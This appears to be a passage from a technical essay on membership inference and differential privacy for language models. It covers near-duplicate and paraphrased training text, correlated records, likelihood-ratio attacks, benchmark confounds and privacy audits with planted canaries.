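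*Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) tests "fuzzy duplicates", short sequences with some of their tokens changed. The researchers planted invented 100-token sequences in books and fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on them. A membership test reached an AUC of 0.90 with ten exact copies, and 0.87 with one original and nine versions that each had four tokens changed. With 32 tokens changed in each version, the AUC was still 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a single copy.

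*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) measures how much a near-copy contributes, as a fraction of an exact copy, by finding how many exact copies would give the same AUC as a set of near-copies. Across four models, a version with 10% of its tokens replaced counted as 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced counted as 0.13 to 0.19. Word order mattered more, since reversing the relative order of just 10% of token pairs reduced the fraction to about 0.53.

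They also searched SlimPajama, a public training corpus whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They chose sequences that still occurred about 1,000 times. On average, each had another 3,000 near-copies with up to 10% of the tokens edited, and more than 20,000 with up to half edited. Removing every repeated run of 50 tokens, another common practice, would still leave about 2,500 near-copies with up to 20% edited. The sequences were unusual by design, so these counts are weak evidence about a private letter with a few copies, but they suggest that near-copies of heavily repeated text can together contribute more to memorization than exact copies.

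### Paraphrases with few words in common

The near-copies discussed so far share most of their wording with the original. To test the effect of shared meaning alone, Liu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the CC-News passages. For each passage, they kept the eight paraphrases that shared the fewest 5-grams with it, which had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.01. After fine-tuning with a single exposure to each text, the membership test flagged 10% of the passages that were absent from the data but had paraphrases in it, at a nominal false positive rate of 5%. The comparable figure for natural near-copies was 88%.

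The result was different when the researchers trained more heavily, fine-tuning GPT-2 for several passes on AG News, another collection of news texts. The paraphrases again shared almost no 5-grams with the originals, but the AUC for detecting the family was 0.89. The model, the data and the amount of training all differed, so the two experiments don't isolate the cause, but they show that a paraphrase can leave a clear trace of the original even when the wording is new. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, likewise found that membership tests become much weaker when a developer paraphrases the training text, though some signal remains under certain kinds of fine-tuning.

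Shilov and colleagues measured paraphrases on the same scale as their altered sequences, using three language models to write them:

| Model that wrote the paraphrases | Shared runs of four tokens, average | Worth of one paraphrase, in exact copies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.7 | 0.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.5 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 0.34 |

The value rose with the number of shared runs, which suggests that the models mainly memorized wording. Replacing 15% of the tokens with random ones gave a higher value of 0.43, even though this damages the meaning. The researchers caution that larger models trained from scratch might memorize meaning more than theirs did.

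By this measure, the patient's four identical pages and the blogger's paraphrase together count as 4.1 to 4.3 exact copies, if a blogger's paraphrase has the same effect as a language model's. Under group privacy, they count as five records. The difference is small for the patient but would be large for a text with two exact copies and a hundred paraphrases.

But the measure concerns the letter's wording, and the patient cares more about her diagnosis, which the blogger's page also contains. A paraphrase that states a fact directly might teach a model that fact, even if it barely helps the model reproduce the original text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) released models that could help test this. They inserted chosen texts, including biographies, into a corpus, pretrained language models on it, and trained further models on paraphrases of those texts.

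## When one document exists because of another

Two web pages can contain the same text because their writers happened to use the same words, or because one writer copied the other. In the membership inference game that Yeom and colleagues defined, which uses random draws, the cap on the attacker's advantage holds when texts repeat by chance but can fail when they repeat through copying.

### Chance copies and copied copies

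Suppose one page in a thousand on the web is the same cookie notice, and a company trains on 10,000 pages drawn independently. The adversary receives a cookie notice and has to guess whether it came from the training set or is a fresh draw. If it is a fresh draw, the training set contains ten cookie notices on average. If it came from the training set, the other 9,999 pages contain about ten more on average, which makes eleven. The adversary has to tell eleven copies from ten, a difference of one record, so the usual cap applies.

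Now suppose private letters rarely leak, but each leaked letter ends up on five pages, and the company collects either all five or none. The training set therefore contains either five copies of the letter the adversary receives or none. These two cases differ by five records, so at ε = 2 the highest possible advantage is 0.996 instead of 0.76. The training procedure is the same in both examples, but a letter in the training set now always comes with its other copies.

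### The mixture game

Humphries and colleagues designed a game to study this kind of dependence. They illustrate it with the hospitals of a city:

1. The developer picks one hospital at random, draws all n training records from its patients, and trains a model.
2. The developer tosses a coin. On heads the adversary receives a record from the training set, and on tails a record from a different hospital.
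3. The adversary knows what each hospital's patients are like, but not which hospital the developer picked, and guesses how the coin fell.

Without the model, the adversary can do no better than chance, because the record is equally likely to come from any hospital regardless of the coin flip. So any advantage must come from the model.

To see where the usual proof breaks down, let z be the record that the adversary receives, R the other n − 1 training records and M the training procedure. If z is a member, the probability of getting a particular model a is

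Σ_R Pr(R | z) · Pr[M(R + z) = a].

If z is not a member, some other record z′ fills its place in the training set, and the probability is

Σ_z′ Pr(z′) · Σ_R Pr(R | z′) · Pr[M(R + z′) = a].

Differential privacy limits the ratio of Pr[M(R + z) = a] to Pr[M(R + z′) = a] to at most e^ε when R is the same in both. Pr(a | z) is the sum over R of Pr(R | z) Pr[M(R + z) = a], and Pr(a | z′) is the corresponding sum for z′. If the developer draws the records independently, Pr(R | z) and Pr(R | z′) both equal Pr(R), so the ratio of the sums is also at most e^ε. In the mixture game, R consists of patients from the same hospital as z in one sum and from the same hospital as z′ in the other. The terms can no longer be matched by R, so the inequality for one record does not limit the ratio of the sums.

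In the extreme case, every hospital has only one possible record, so the training set is n identical copies, and the adversary has to tell n copies of z from n copies of something else. Applying the definition n times gives a factor of e^(nε). For 10,000 records and ε = 0.01, that is e^100, which is no limit in practice. Humphries and colleagues call this example pathological. They summarise their result by saying that ε scales with the size of the training set, which is right for their game because a different hospital changes every record. For a letter on five pages, only five records change, so the factor is e^(5ε) however large the corpus is.

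### Experiments with hospitals, schools and census rows

Humphries and colleagues tested the game on six public tabular datasets. They trained small neural networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units each, using a differentially private optimiser at various values of ε, with δ = 10⁻⁵. Members came from one group and non-members from another. For comparison, they also drew members and non-members at random from the two groups combined. They used existing attacks, such as flagging every record whose loss is below a threshold, which were not designed to exploit the dependence.

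| Data | Members | Non-members | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census, split in two by a clustering algorithm | 10,000 from one cluster | 10,000 from the other | Close to perfect from ε = 1 upwards |
| Criminal defendants, split the same way | 2,000 from one cluster | 2,000 from the other | Almost perfect at ε = 10 |
| Heart patients | 123 to 303 from one hospital | 617 to 797 from three others | Much higher than with shuffled data |
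| Portuguese school students | 423 from one school | 226 from another | Higher than with shuffled data |
| Texas hospital stays | 10,000 from one health region | 10,000 from the rest | Somewhat higher than with shuffled data |
| US census, as two research teams prepared it | 10,000 from one team's version | 10,000 from the other's | Much higher than with shuffled data |

The census result at ε = 1 is clearly above the cap of 0.46 for independent records. The result for criminal defendants at ε = 10 is not above the cap, which is 0.9999 at that ε. In the last row, private training hardly reduced the leakage. The researchers attribute this partly to the large training set, because DP-SGD needs less noise when there are more records.

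Another experiment varied the share of men in the training set while keeping the non-members half men and half women. A model trained only on women at ε = 0.01 leaked about as much as a model trained without privacy on equal numbers of men and women. With independent records, the cap on the attack's advantage at ε = 0.01 is 0.005. But when at least three quarters of the training set were men, the advantage could be negative. Incomes in this dataset were easier to predict for women, so the attack mistook the women among the non-members for members.

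That suggests the attacks were mainly detecting which group a record belonged to. The game never tests them on a patient from the hospital that supplied the training data whose own record was not used. They would probably have flagged such a patient too, since models trained on a biased sample were about as accurate on new records with the same bias as on their training records. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of memorization in language models, calls finding out what kind of data a model learned from "distribution inference" and distinguishes it from membership inference. Differential privacy does not try to hide the kind of data, just as it does not hide the link between smoking and cancer in Dwork and Roth's example.

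For the small heart datasets, the advantage slightly exceeded the cap even after shuffling. The cause may be that the strongest attack used the true losses to set its threshold, which gives some advantage by luck when there are only a few hundred records. Humphries and colleagues instead suggest that the cause is their drawing distinct records, whereas the proof allows repeats. This seems unlikely, because a random set of distinct records that includes z still differs by one swap from a random set that leaves it out.

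The experiments did not use language models, and the researchers removed duplicate rows before training. The results therefore show that a shared source can break the cap, but they do not measure the effect of repeated text.

### Does differential privacy assume independence?

Many papers conclude from examples like these that differential privacy assumes independent records. *Correlated Data in Differential Privacy* (2020), a survey, lists this assumption as one of its main differences from a later definition. The argument has four steps:

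1. A privacy guarantee should limit what an adversary can learn about a person from the published result.
2. Other people's records can contain information about that person.
3. Differential privacy limits the influence of one record.
4. So it limits what an adversary can learn about the person only if the records are independent, or if the adversary already knows all the others.

Tschantz and colleagues trace this line of criticism to 2011, when Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala published *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*. They argued that a privacy definition should hide the evidence that someone took part. In one example, Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, and the two become friends. Deleting Bob's account and connections leaves Alice and Charlie's friendship in the data, though it would not exist without him. In 2012 they wrote that "assumptionless privacy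 definitions are a myth", arguing that without assumptions about how the data arose, a definition strong enough to protect everyone would allow almost nothing to be published.

In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, who named differential privacy, published a proof, developed with Moni Naor, that no useful statistic can rule out every disclosure about a person, because an adversary may hold outside information that, combined with the statistic, reveals something about them. Dwork therefore chose a different guarantee for differential privacy. A harmful disclosure about a person may still happen, but "it will not be the presence of her data that causes it".

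The two sides therefore agree on the mathematics, including the third and fourth steps, but disagree about the first, that is, about what a privacy guarantee is for. Tschantz and colleagues make this precise by separating observing from intervening. Seeing the letter on the forum's page gives a reason to think that other pages have it too, but blanking that page in the corpus doesn't change the others. Differential privacy limits the effect of blanking the page. They prove that limiting the effect of any such intervention on one record, for every possible population, is equivalent to differential privacy with the same ε, and the proof doesn't assume that records are independent. The matching definition in terms of observing, called Bayesian differential privacy, is strictly stronger. Differential privacy implies it only under one of the two conditions in the fourth step.

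The second of those conditions, that the adversary knows everything else, is not the worst case here. An adversary who has read the other four copies of the letter already knows the diagnosis and can learn very little more from the model, while an adversary who has read none of them can learn the diagnosis from the combined effect of all five pages on the model. This is consistent with the earlier proof that extra knowledge never hurts the adversary, because that proof concerns how often the adversary guesses correctly in total, and this comparison concerns how much the model adds to what the adversary already knew.

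Tschantz and colleagues are right that the definition makes no assumption about how a corpus's pages came about. The inequality holds for any corpus, and the papers that say otherwise are describing what they want it to imply. Humphries and colleagues are careful to say that their results do not mean differential privacy is broken or flawed, only that its guarantee does not cover membership inference when they define it with dependent data.

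The critics' worry still applies to the patient, because blanking one page at a time can make it look as if no page was responsible. Hartmann and colleagues describe a way to check whether a model memorized a fact from a particular record by training another model without that record and seeing whether an attack can still recover the fact. If each of five pages is enough on its own for the model to learn the diagnosis, the attack will succeed whichever page is missing, and the check will wrongly indicate that none of them was the source. Only removing all five together would show that they were. The causal framework can describe an intervention on several records at once, but the published ε covers only one.

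Frank McSherry, another of the inventors, defends the narrower promise by distinguishing secrets *from* you (data you supplied) from secrets *about* you (which others may supply or infer). He commented at length when Princeton CITP's *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data* introduced a new definition for dependent records. He has also questioned whether preventing all inferences about people is desirable, since that would prevent a good deal of science, and challenged the critics to show that doing so is a form of privacy. Tschantz and colleagues knew of no explicit reply.

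They conclude that the causal view helps a person decide whether to contribute data, while the other view matters to the contributors as a group. Their example is a model that predicts sexual orientation from photographs of faces. If its training was differentially private, a person gains almost nothing by refusing to take part, because the model would work on their photograph anyway. Someone who objects to the model has to persuade others to refuse. The patient has even less control, because she did not contribute any of the five pages.

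### A stranger, a friend and a newspaper

The views give different answers when the pages come about in different ways. Suppose that, besides the forum's page, the corpus contains a stranger's copy of the letter, a post by a friend whom the patient told about her diagnosis, and a newspaper article that quotes a sentence from the letter:

| Page | Still there if the company drops the forum's page? | Would it exist if the letter had never leaked? | Does it reveal the diagnosis? |
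|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's copy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Friend's paraphrase | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Newspaper quotation | Yes | No | Yes |

If each page is one record, the guarantee for the forum's page covers only what changes when the company drops that page. The other three pages stay, so the guarantee doesn't cover their effect.

The stranger's copy exists because of the letter, so the leak's effect on the model includes the effect of both the stranger's page and the forum's, and the limit is 2ε. Both sides would accept that figure, although McSherry might add that the stranger, not the company that trained the model, wronged the patient.

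The views disagree about the friend's post. It resembles the letter only because both describe the same diagnosis. The post would exist even if the letter had not leaked, so it is not an effect of the letter. But an adversary can learn the diagnosis as easily from the post as from the letter, so a definition based on what adversaries learn has to count it. Which answer is right depends on whether the secret is the letter or the illness, and for the patient it is the illness.

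The newspaper article would not exist, at least in this form, without the leak, so it counts as an effect of the letter even though it contains only one of the letter's sentences. If a news agency sends the article to fifty papers, the leak changes fifty more records. But by then the public may already be debating the letter, and many people would say the newspaper made the disclosure and a model that repeats it adds little harm.

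*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* argues that cases like the friend's are normal in language, because people write to tell others things. In its main example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks her about custody of the children and later mentions the divorce to Charlie. Deleting all of Alice's messages would leave Bob's question, and deleting their whole conversation would still leave what Bob told Charlie. Even a guarantee for all of one user's text would therefore not cover Alice's secret.

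The number of people who know a secret has no fixed limit either. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about shell companies, for over a year before publishing. Their messages were not copies of one another, so removing duplicates would not have hidden the subject. A guarantee that weakens with every extra record gives the least protection to a secret shared this widely, although the sharing did not make it less sensitive. The paper says that private training reduces leakage, but concludes that developers should train language models on text that people meant for the public. By that standard, the patient's letter should not be in the corpus, even though anyone can read it on the forum.

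### Definitions for correlated data

Some researchers have tried to build the dependence into the definition. The best-known framework comes from Kifer and Machanavajjhala, in *Pufferfish*, who wanted experts in a field to be able to write a privacy definition for their own data without being experts in privacy. A Pufferfish definition has three ingredients, which *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) sets out:

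- a list of secrets, such as "the letter leaked" and "the letter did not leak"
- the pairs of secrets that an adversary must not be able to tell apart
- a set of probability distributions that could have produced the data, each representing what some adversary might believe

The guarantee is that, for every pair of secrets s and s′ and every distribution θ in the set,

Pr[M(X) = w | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X) = w | s′, θ]

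for every result w. The dataset X is now random too, so the probabilities take into account whatever copies tend to accompany the secret.

Suppose that 99% of leaked letters end up on one page and 1% on five, and that the leak has no other effect on the corpus. If training is differentially private with ε = 0.5 per page, the leak changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 0.99 · e^0.5 + 0.01 · e^2.5, or about 1.75. This gives a Pufferfish guarantee of 0.56, compared with 2.5 from group privacy for five pages. At ε = 2 per page, the 1% of letters on five pages account for most of the sum, and the Pufferfish guarantee is 5.4, compared with 10 from group privacy.

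The smaller ε depends on the assumption about what adversaries believe. An adversary who knows that this patient's letter went to five pages has a different belief from the one in the calculation. If the guarantee covers her belief, ε goes from 0.5 back to 2.5. If it doesn't, the published ε is too low for her. A developer would need a credible model of how private text spreads across the web, and would have to decide which adversaries the guarantee leaves out.

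A related definition, from *Blowfish Privacy* by He, Machanavajjhala and Ding (2014), lets the publisher of the data write a policy that lists the secrets and what an adversary may already know about the data. *Correlated Data in Differential Privacy* treats Bayesian differential privacy as a special case of Pufferfish. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a doctoral thesis, shows that definitions for adversaries with partial knowledge also fail when data are correlated, and repairs one of them with a causal version. The simplest alternative is to treat everyone whose data are correlated as one record, but *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) notes that the noise this requires becomes unmanageable as the groups grow.

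Pufferfish also has a weakness that matters for training, because two procedures that each satisfy it can together reveal a secret. Suppose a dataset contains the patient's diagnosis, positive or negative, and the result of an unrelated coin toss. One procedure publishes only whether "positive" coincides with "heads", which reveals nothing about the diagnosis to an adversary who doesn't know the toss. Another publishes only the toss, which also reveals nothing about the diagnosis. Together they reveal the diagnosis exactly. Ordinary differential privacy rules out both procedures, since changing one record would always change the result.

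Bai, He and colleagues (2026) write in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* that Pufferfish definitions are rarely used in practice because their privacy losses don't always add up as they do in differential privacy. They prove which extra conditions make the losses add up. DP-SGD depends on that addition, so a developer who wanted a Pufferfish guarantee for a language model would need to show that the losses still add up over all the training steps.

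## An adversary who measures perplexity

The patient and the forum owner cannot retrain the company's model, and neither knows the rest of its training data. But if the model's weights are public, or its interface returns token probabilities, either of them can compute the letter's perplexity under the model and, if it is low, suspect the company of training on the letter.

### Why the cap covers perplexity

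Let f(a) be the perplexity of a trained model a on the letter. Let T be any set of perplexities, such as "below 10", and let S be the set of all models whose perplexity is in T. Then

Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ T] = Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

= e^ε · Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ T] + δ.

So the perplexity has the same (ε, δ) guarantee as the model. This is the post-processing property of differential privacy, and its proof uses nothing specific to perplexity. The function f can combine the scores of a million texts, or compare the model with others the adversary trained on their own data. It can also involve random choices, provided they do not depend on the training data. The proof fails only if f has some other access to that data, for example through a second model the company trained on the same corpus without differential privacy.

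A perplexity threshold therefore has the same cap as any other test of the same question. At ε = 2, the cap is 0.76 for the forum owner and 0.98 for the patient with four verbatim copies, even if both measure the same perplexity. How close each gets to the cap depends mainly on what they compare that perplexity with.

### One threshold for every text

The simplest test flags a text as training data if its perplexity is below some fixed value. But a cookie notice has a low perplexity in almost any model, and a letter full of rare names has a high one even in a model that trained on it.

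An example shows how much this matters. It uses the average loss per token, which gives the same tests as perplexity because one rises with the other. Suppose that:

- training on a text once lowers its loss by 0.1
- the loss on the same text varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.1
- texts differ in difficulty, with an average loss of 3 and a standard deviation of 1
- all of these variations follow bell curves.

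Suppose the letter is a text of average difficulty. Its loss is then about 3.0 in models that did not train on it and 2.9 in models that did. An adversary who knows both numbers can set the threshold halfway between them, at 2.95. This calibrated test has an advantage of 2Φ(0.5) − 1, or about 0.38.

When the adversary applies the threshold of 2.95 to every text, the advantage falls to 0.04. The losses vary with difficulty as well as between runs, so their standard deviation is √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, and the mean losses of members and non-members are only about a tenth of a standard deviation apart.

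| | Calibrated test | One threshold for all texts |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 69% | 52% |
| Non-members flagged | 31% | 48% |
| Advantage | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Members found at a 1% false-positive rate | 9.2% | 1.3% |

A failed perplexity attack is not evidence that ε is small. The second test's advantage of 0.04 shows only that ε is at least 0.08, but two bell curves one standard deviation apart are impossible under any guarantee with ε below about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. An auditor who tried only the second test might therefore wrongly conclude that the model leaks almost nothing.

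The gap is just as wide in real models. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, trained a small GPT-2 for 20 passes over half of a million Wikipedia sentences. A single loss threshold was right 50.0% of the time, the same as guessing, while their calibrated attack was right 65.6% of the time, an advantage of 0.31. With an image classifier, the single threshold was right 60% of the time, but it mostly identified easy images. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where membership should have been most certain, only 48% were members.

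Even one reference model can make a membership inference attack much more accurate. Tran, Liu and Xiong (2025), in *Tokens for Learning, Tokens for Unlearning*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 3,000 Wikipedia passages. An attack using the loss alone had an AUC of 0.58, and subtracting a reference model's loss raised it to 0.97.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, gives the best possible test between two fully specified possibilities. For any false-positive rate, the test with the highest true-positive rate works out how probable the observation is under each possibility, and answers "member" when the ratio is above a threshold. Ideally the observation would be the whole model, but nobody can calculate the probability of a particular set of a billion parameters. Carlini and colleagues replace the model with a single number, its score on the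 text in question. They call the result the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA:

1. Train many reference models, also called shadow models, on random samples of similar data. Half of them train on the letter and half do not.
2. Score the letter with every reference model. For classifiers, Carlini and colleagues use log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, because this follows a bell curve more closely than the loss does.
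3. Fit one bell curve to the scores of the models that trained on the letter and another to the rest. This takes only four numbers, two means and two variances.
4. Score the letter with the target model and divide the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second.

Suppose the target model's loss on the letter in the example is 2.85. That is half a standard deviation below the average loss for models that trained on the letter and one and a half below the average for the others. The likelihood ratio is e^((1.5² − 0.5²)/2), or about 2.7. Someone who began with a 1% suspicion should raise it to about 2.7%.

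Training the reference models takes most of the compute. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 for most datasets and 64 for the largest. The same models work for every text, because each text is in a random half of the training sets. They also describe an "offline" version, in which no reference model trains on the letter, so the attacker can prepare the models before choosing a text. The attacker then checks only whether the target's score is unusually good for a non-member. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the offline version found at most 20% fewer members. In theory, an offline attacker is as limited as the adversary in Kaissis and colleagues' hospital example, and so cannot run the lemma's best test.

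### What the reference models contain

To calibrate a test, somebody has to decide which copies of the letter to remove from the reference models' training data. The test is for record membership if the forum owner removes only the forum's page, and for text presence if the patient removes every copy.

Suppose that each copy lowers the loss by 0.1, and that the company trained on the three other verbatim copies but not the forum's. The letter's loss in the company's model is then about 2.7. A forum owner whose reference models contained no copies would use the threshold of 2.95 and wrongly flag the letter in 99.4% of training runs. Liu and colleagues measured this mistake with near-copies of news stories. If the reference models contained the other three copies, the threshold would be 2.65 and the advantage would again be 0.38.

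For the patient, copies make detection easier:

| Copies in separate records | Fall in loss | Advantage, calibrated for that number of copies | Advantage, one threshold for all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1.0 | above 0.9999 | 0.38 |

In this example, the crude test needs ten copies to do as well as the calibrated test does with one.

The assumption that each copy has the same effect is realistic for small numbers of copies. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested it on OLMo 2 1B, a language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published its training data and their exact order. They re-ran a stage of its training that covers 50 billion tokens, replacing about 0.2% of the sequences with other documents. To choose these, they paired documents from the same source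 with similar length and difficulty, and tossed a coin to decide which of each pair to insert. The institute's own run used the same data in the same order apart from the replacements, so it served as the control.

Inserting a document once lowered its loss by an average of 0.022 per token compared with its partner. For scientific papers inserted up to 32 times, the effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. Somewhere between four and eight copies, a test with a 1% false-positive rate began to detect most of the papers.

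Papers that the researchers never inserted also became more predictable, by 0.042 per token, which was more than the 0.023 that insertion added for such papers. The researchers had searched the original training data for shared passages of 40 words or more, so copying is unlikely to be the cause. The more likely cause is that their run trained on more scientific papers overall. A low score for an absent document therefore has at least two explanations. It can correctly show that the text was present elsewhere, or it can reflect training on many documents of the same kind.

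### One memorized sentence in a long page

Perplexity is based on the average loss per token, so it can change very little when a model memorizes a short passage in a long document. Suppose a 1,000-token page includes a 20-token sentence about a patient's diagnosis. If the model has memorized that sentence, its loss per token might fall from 3 to almost 0 while the loss on the other 980 tokens stays at 3. The page's average loss would then fall by only 0.06, and its perplexity would fall from 20.1 to 18.9.

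If the page's loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 between training runs, a calibrated test of the page has an advantage of 0.24. The loss on the sentence alone is noisier because it averages over fewer tokens, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 if tokens vary independently. But the sentence's loss falls by 3, so the advantage is about 0.97. The patient should test the sentence she cares about. If she tests every sentence on the page, she needs a much stricter threshold, since one of fifty sentences may well look suspicious by chance.

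Researchers have begun to use this in their attacks. JetBrains' *Our Research on Membership Inference Attacks and Preventing Privacy Leaks* describes a version of LiRA that models the loss at each position and how these losses depend on one another, while the usual version uses only their average. The new version found up to 87.5 times as much memorization.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes JetBrains's own attack, EZ-MIA, which needs no reference model except the public base model that was fine-tuned. The attack looks only at the tokens that the fine-tuned model fails to predict. It adds up the rises and falls in their probabilities from the base model to the fine-tuned one, and divides the total rise by the total fall. Fine-tuning on a text tends to raise the probability of its tokens even where the model still guesses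 wrong. The attack runs each of the two models once per text, whereas two earlier attacks need about 42 and 101 runs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, JetBrains found it up to nine times as effective as the attacks it was compared with. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, however, EZ-MIA flagged 63% of absent passages, so it too can mistake near-copies for the record itself.

### Benchmarks that separate texts by date

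An attack can also look much better than it is. To test one, researchers need texts that were in the training data and texts that were not, and for commercial models they have often used dates to tell the two apart. The WikiMIA benchmark treats Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 as members and pages from 2023 onwards as non-members. The older pages will probably have lower perplexity because the training data also contains newspaper and blog coverage of the same events. Perplexity could then separate the two groups even if the developer had not trained on any Wikipedia pages.

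Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to tell members from non-members without using a language model. On WikiMIA, a simple classifier that counted words found 94.7% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, and checking whether every date in a text was before 2023 found 52.3%. The best published attack, which did use a language model, found 43.2%. On all eight benchmarks they examined, a blind method did better than the best published attack.

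Narrowing the gap in time reduced the problem but did not remove it. One benchmark compared scientific papers from February 2023 with those from March. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4" or a term from a conference template. A blind test still slightly outperformed the best attack.

The word-counting classifier has an advantage of about 0.90 on WikiMIA, well above the cap of 0.76 at ε = 2. This doesn't contradict the cap, which compares the same text under two training sets, while the benchmark compares two groups of texts under one training set. The classifier would have the same advantage even if the model had ε = 0.

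### Newer benchmarks and repeated text

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench* that removing duplicates can itself make members and non-members different. Suppose a rare notice occurs twice in a corpus that researchers split at random into training and held-out data. They then deduplicate the training data, but remove only the held-out texts that match it. If both copies land in the training data, one is removed, whereas if both land in the held-out data, both remain. Pairs of copies are then more common among the non-members. Wang and colleagues cite a word-counting classifier that reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on some datasets split in this way.

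Their solution uses the order of training. Developers shuffle the sequences before training, so those seen before any given step come from the same distribution as those seen after it. Wang and colleagues took a saved copy of each model partway through its first pass and used the sequences it had already seen as members and later ones as non-members. As expected, word-based classifiers did no better than guessing on this split. Six published attacks, including a plain loss threshold, also did no better than guessing on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with AUCs from 0.487 to 0.513.

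*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched members and non-members in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality. It also rejected any non-member if 20% or more of its 13-token runs occurred in the training data. Dropping the matching changed the attacks' AUCs by up to 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC rose by 0.29 for perplexity and fell by 0.31 for a test that divides the loss by the size of the compressed text.

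Wang and colleagues' non-members are sequences that the model has not yet been trained on, but some may contain text that appeared in an earlier training sequence, so their benchmark tests record membership. Shi and colleagues' filter removes most such cases, so their benchmark is closer to a test of text presence. In one of their collections of web pages, the average member occurs nine times in the training data. If each occurrence is a separate record, the limit for nine records applies to the advantage, and a result above 0.76, the limit for one record, would not disprove a guarantee of ε = 2.

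Repetition was not the main reason texts were detectable there. Attacks that worked at all had an average AUC of 0.62 on those web pages and 0.74 on a set of worked mathematics solutions that occur only 1.5 times each on average.

### How strong current attacks are

The weak results on pretrained models could mean that the attacks are poor, or that the models leak little about membership. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by running LiRA at a scale beyond most researchers' budgets. They trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on C4, and used 128 of them in each attack. When the models saw each text once, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70. Larger models were not consistently easier to attack.

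With a model of 140 million parameters, the attack's AUC rose from 0.57 after one pass over the training data to 0.80 after ten. Ten passes over one copy of a document may affect the model much as one pass over ten copies would, but DP-SGD's ε accounts only for the repeated passes.

Banaei and colleagues had a better reference model than any attacker could obtain, because it had trained on the same data in the same order. It gave an AUC of 0.767, close to that of the calibrated test in the worked example. But at a 1% false-positive rate it found only 3.8% of members, or 8.8% after adjusting for the model's uncertainty at each token, because the effect of a single exposure varied too much between documents. A reference model trained on the data in a different order kept 92% of the AUC's margin over random guessing, so an attacker who can repeat the whole training stage loses little by not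 knowing the order.

| Setting | Attack | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, pretraining (Wang and colleagues) | Six attacks without reference models | 0.49–0.51 |
| OLMo 2, pretraining (Shi and colleagues) | Perplexity | 0.56 |
| Models of up to 1 billion parameters, one pass (Hayes and colleagues) | LiRA, 128 reference models | 0.55–0.70 |
| OLMo 2 1B, one exposure late in training (Banaei and colleagues) | The same model without the documents | 0.77 |
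| GPT-2, fine-tuned (Tran and colleagues) | Loss alone | 0.58 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned (Tran and colleagues) | Loss minus that of a reference model | 0.97 |

In ordinary pretraining, a single copy of a text leaves so faint a trace that even a compute-heavy attack can rarely tell whether that particular document was in the training data. Fine-tuning on a few thousand texts leaves a much clearer trace. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a strong relationship between LiRA's success and the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on its training data. This fits the pattern, since the ratio is usually close to one after a single pass over a huge corpus.

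Collections are easier to detect than single documents. When Banaei and colleagues averaged the scores of 20 documents at a time, the AUC was 0.99. A forum owner has a far better chance of finding out whether the company used the forum than whether it used a single page. Including or excluding a whole forum also changes many records at once, so the cap for one record does not apply.

An attacker who can identify training texts can't necessarily extract them. In one of Hayes and colleagues' models, 713 of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members were members. The researchers estimated that an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of producing even the easiest of them. Conversely, a language model can complete heavily repeated passages, as VaultGemma does, while a perplexity test finds almost no evidence of membership for ordinary pretraining text.

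### Audits with planted texts

A privacy audit uses a membership test to find a lower bound on ε. The auditor invents texts, known as canaries, and plants a random half of them in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which ones were included. If the training procedure has ε = 1 and δ = 0, each guess has at most a 73% chance of being right. If about 84 of 100 guesses are right, the auditor can be 99% confident that ε is above 1.

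Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, used this method on language models they had fine-tuned with DP-SGD at ε = 4. They saw only the finished model's token probabilities and trained no reference models. Earlier audits usually used random strings as canaries. Panda and colleagues instead ended each canary with a token that occurs nowhere else in the training data, which makes it easy to detect that the model was trained on the canary. For a small GPT-2, the best of these audits gave a lower limit on ε of 1.01 at 99% confidence, while random canaries gave 0.

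The result depended heavily on the design, although the guarantee was ε = 4 every time:

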